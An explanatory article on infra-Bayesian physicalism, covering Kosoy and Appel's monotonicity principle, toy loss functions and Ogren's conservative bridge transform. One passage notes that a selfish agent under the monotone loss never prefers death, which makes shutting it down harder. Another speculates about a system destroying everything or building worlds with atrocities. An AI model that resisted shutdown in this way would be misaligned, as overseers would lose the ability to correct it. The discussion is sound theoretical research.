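Kosoy illustrates the principle with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Its loss must be highest if it has neither experience and lowest if it has both. For example, the loss could be 10 for neither, 7 for red only, and 2 for green only or both. This agent much prefers green rooms to red ones, but it can't hate red rooms so much that it would rather see nothing.

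Destroying the whole universe is then always the worst possible outcome. Creating another world unconnected to ours can never make things worse, whatever happens there, and no world is so bad that it would be better if it didn't exist. These conclusions ignore the loss's dependence on what programs output, although Kosoy doesn't think including it would change them much. Filan raised the case of one program representing a happy man and another representing an unfortunate person who wishes they didn't exist. The agent can't want the first program to run and the second not to.

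Kosoy and Appel also define a loss for selfish agents that satisfies the principle. It depends on the best history the agent experiences, and if that history ends early, the loss is calculated as if the worst possible continuation followed. Suppose a full life lasts two days and each painful day adds 5 to the loss. An agent that dies after one good day has a loss of 5, as if its second day had been painful. An agent that dies before the first day has a loss of 10, as if both days had been painful. The agent therefore never has a reason to prefer death. Kosoy and Appel note that this is a drawback if we want a selfish agent to let us shut it down. If another copy of the agent has two good days, the loss is 0, however much the first copy suffers.

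The principle does less harm when the bad outcome would replace a better one. Suppose each possible history of a society scores 2 without torture and 8 with it, and the loss is the lowest score among the histories that run, or 10 if none do. This loss satisfies the principle, because running more histories can never raise it. But if the society can have only one of these histories, the agent will prevent the torture, because the torture would raise the loss from 2 to 8.

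Kosoy and Appel use a similar toy example, in which an AI system acts on the monotone version of its user's loss, to argue that the results would probably be close to what the user wants. One exception is a choice between destroying everything and allowing an even worse future, although something must already have gone terribly wrong to leave only those options. The system might also create several unconnected worlds, some of them terrible. It would usually have no incentive to do this, but a system with several users might build a separate world for each. Alice's world could then contain things that Bob considers atrocities. Kosoy and Appel say their argument needs more careful analysis because they may have overlooked other failures.

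If the society's history leaves out a sealed simulation in someone's basement, the simulation can run S without raising the loss, so the agent has no reason to turn it off.

### Four ways to respond

Kosoy and Appel recognized that people's preferences seem to violate the principle, since we can imagine worlds we would call worse than nothing. They suggested four responses, roughly in order of plausibility.

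The most plausible, in their view, is that perfect physicalists must satisfy the principle but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Our ancestors had no need to be, and it took centuries for people to stop treating human minds as metaphysically special. A theory of human values might then have to add something to physics, such as a rule that predicts which of several copies' experiences will be mine. This may explain why people have the forbidden preferences, but it isn't a reason to abandon them. Someone who wants S not to run is probably thinking of the person who suffers in S, and needn't believe that minds are metaphysically special.

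Alternatively, the formalism may be wrong. Kosoy and Appel mentioned an easy fix, which is to keep only the contributions in which the fewest facts about programs are manifest. They objected that this would break the connection between detailed and coarse descriptions, and expected it to "spoil ability to learn in some way".

They also suggest that people may not fully believe in death. An agent has never died before, so if it has an open mind, it should give some probability to surviving death in some form. Suppose that a life of agony and certain annihilation both have a loss of 10, and the agent gives a 10% chance to a pleasant afterlife with a loss of 0. Death then has an expected loss of 9, so the agent prefers it to agony without violating the principle. But this seems to get people's reasons wrong, because someone who would choose death over endless torture probably wouldn't change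 their mind if we convinced them that death is the end.

The last response is to accept the odd consequences as correct. We would then have to agree that a universe containing nothing but torture is at least as good as an empty one.

About a year later, Kosoy still regarded the apparent conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

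### A transform that can say no

In April 2025, Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* introduced a *conservative bridge transform*, crediting Kosoy with the mathematics. It calls the original version the *liberal* bridge transform. The conservative version develops the repair that Kosoy and Appel had mentioned. We start with Br(Θ) and go through four steps:

1. Keep only the maximal contributions. A contribution is maximal if we can't get another member of Br(Θ) from it by adding weight or by moving weight to larger sets α.
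2. Apply every function *s* to these contributions, and delete any weight on a computational universe that is no longer in its α. Keep all the results.
3. Add all mixtures of these results, and any limits that the mixtures approach.
4. Add every contribution that we can get by removing weight.

The second step ensures the result is consistent. If α leaves an output open, the hypothesis must also allow that output to be the correct one. The fourth step removes weight but doesn't move any to smaller sets α, so it doesn't bring back the possibility that everything runs.

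For the rock, Br(Θ) includes contributions with weight on α = {0}. We can move this weight to α = {0, 1} and still pass the original test, so these contributions aren't maximal and the first step discards them. Only α = {0, 1} remains, so P isn't running. For the calculator, α can't be {0, 1} because the screen shows the output. The largest sets allowed are {0} and {1}, so P still runs.

| | Calculator | Rock |
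|---|---|---|
| Possible sets α | {0} or {1} | {0, 1} |
| Worst-case loss if P is good | 0 | 1 |
| Worst-case loss if P is bad | 1 | 0 |

An agent that thinks P is bad now has a reason to choose the rock. For the agent that cares about H and S, the losses return to those of the everyday view: 0 for running H, 11 for running S and 1 for leaving the computer off. An agent can also have a reason not to work out in full how a tortured person would respond. It had no such reason under the original transform, because the torture might be running anyway.

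The conservative transform doesn't change the worst case for a loss that satisfies the monotonicity principle. For such a loss, the worst case is one in which as few programs run as possible, and the first step keeps those cases. The later steps add only cases that were already in Br(Θ). The conservative transform therefore affects only losses that the principle would have excluded.

In the original theory, the loss of a selfish agent with several copies had to depend on its best-off copy. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* notes that many other losses are now possible, so a selfish agent could presumably also care about its worst-off copy.

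### What the change costs

If one hypothesis is a narrower version of another, its original transform is also narrower. Learning more therefore never adds a possibility or raises the worst-case loss. The conservative transform doesn't have this property.

Ogren shows this with a program that outputs 1 or 2 in a universe with only one possible physical state. Fixing the output as 1 narrows the hypothesis but changes α from {1, 2} to {1}, which the broader hypothesis excluded. For an agent that thinks the program is bad, the worst-case loss rises from 0 to 1.

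This undermines one of the main reasons for using sets of probability assignments. Kosoy told Filan that an agent with such a set is guaranteed to do at least as well as its worst case, as long as the truth lies somewhere in the set. In Ogren's example, the true hypothesis lies within the broader one, but it gives a loss of 1, while the agent's worst case was a loss of 0.

One could reply that the agent should never have reached the narrower hypothesis, because nothing in such a universe could have calculated the output, but that reply doesn't help with more detailed descriptions of physics. If we add the key to a description of the computer that encrypts the output of S, the conservative transform goes from implying that S isn't running to implying that it is. The agent has learned only that the physical world contains another digit, and nothing about mathematics. Downward closure was meant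 to prevent this sort of mistake.

Suppose someone offers the agent a payment worth 0.2 to leave this computer on, and S raises the loss by 1 if it runs. An agent using the conservative transform and a description that omits the key expects no loss from S, so it accepts. An agent using the original transform also accepts, because it expects S to add 1 to the loss whether the computer is on or off. If we then tell the agent about the key, it refuses under the conservative transform but still accepts under the original one. The original transform avoids false reassurance about S only by making the agent's choices insensitive to S. The conservative transform seems clearly better for someone who wants to prevent suffering.

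Kosoy and Appel expected the change to make learning harder, but whether it does is still an open question. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the lack of a connection to learning theory the framework's biggest remaining gap. Nobody had yet defined regret for these agents (how much worse they do than if they had known the truth from the start) in a way that makes learning possible. Any harm to learning should affect only agents that want some programs not to run, the ones the change was meant to help, because the two transforms agree about all other losses.

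Some earlier work also needs rechecking with the new transform. Several of the proofs about quantum mechanics rely on the monotonicity principle, so Ogren suggests studying quantum mechanics again without it. Ogren also suggests listing the properties that a bridge transform should have and proving that only one transform has them all. Such a list couldn't include both full compatibility with more detailed descriptions and the ability to show that a program isn't running.

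Kosoy writes in her notes on learning in infra-Bayesian physicalism that she thinks an agent can't in general learn which physical theory is true, because the world may contain traps, meaning mistakes the agent can't undo. It can learn about computable mathematics if it has enough computing power and we can ignore the side effects of its computations. An agent that wants S not to run can't always ignore these side effects, since running S may be one of them.
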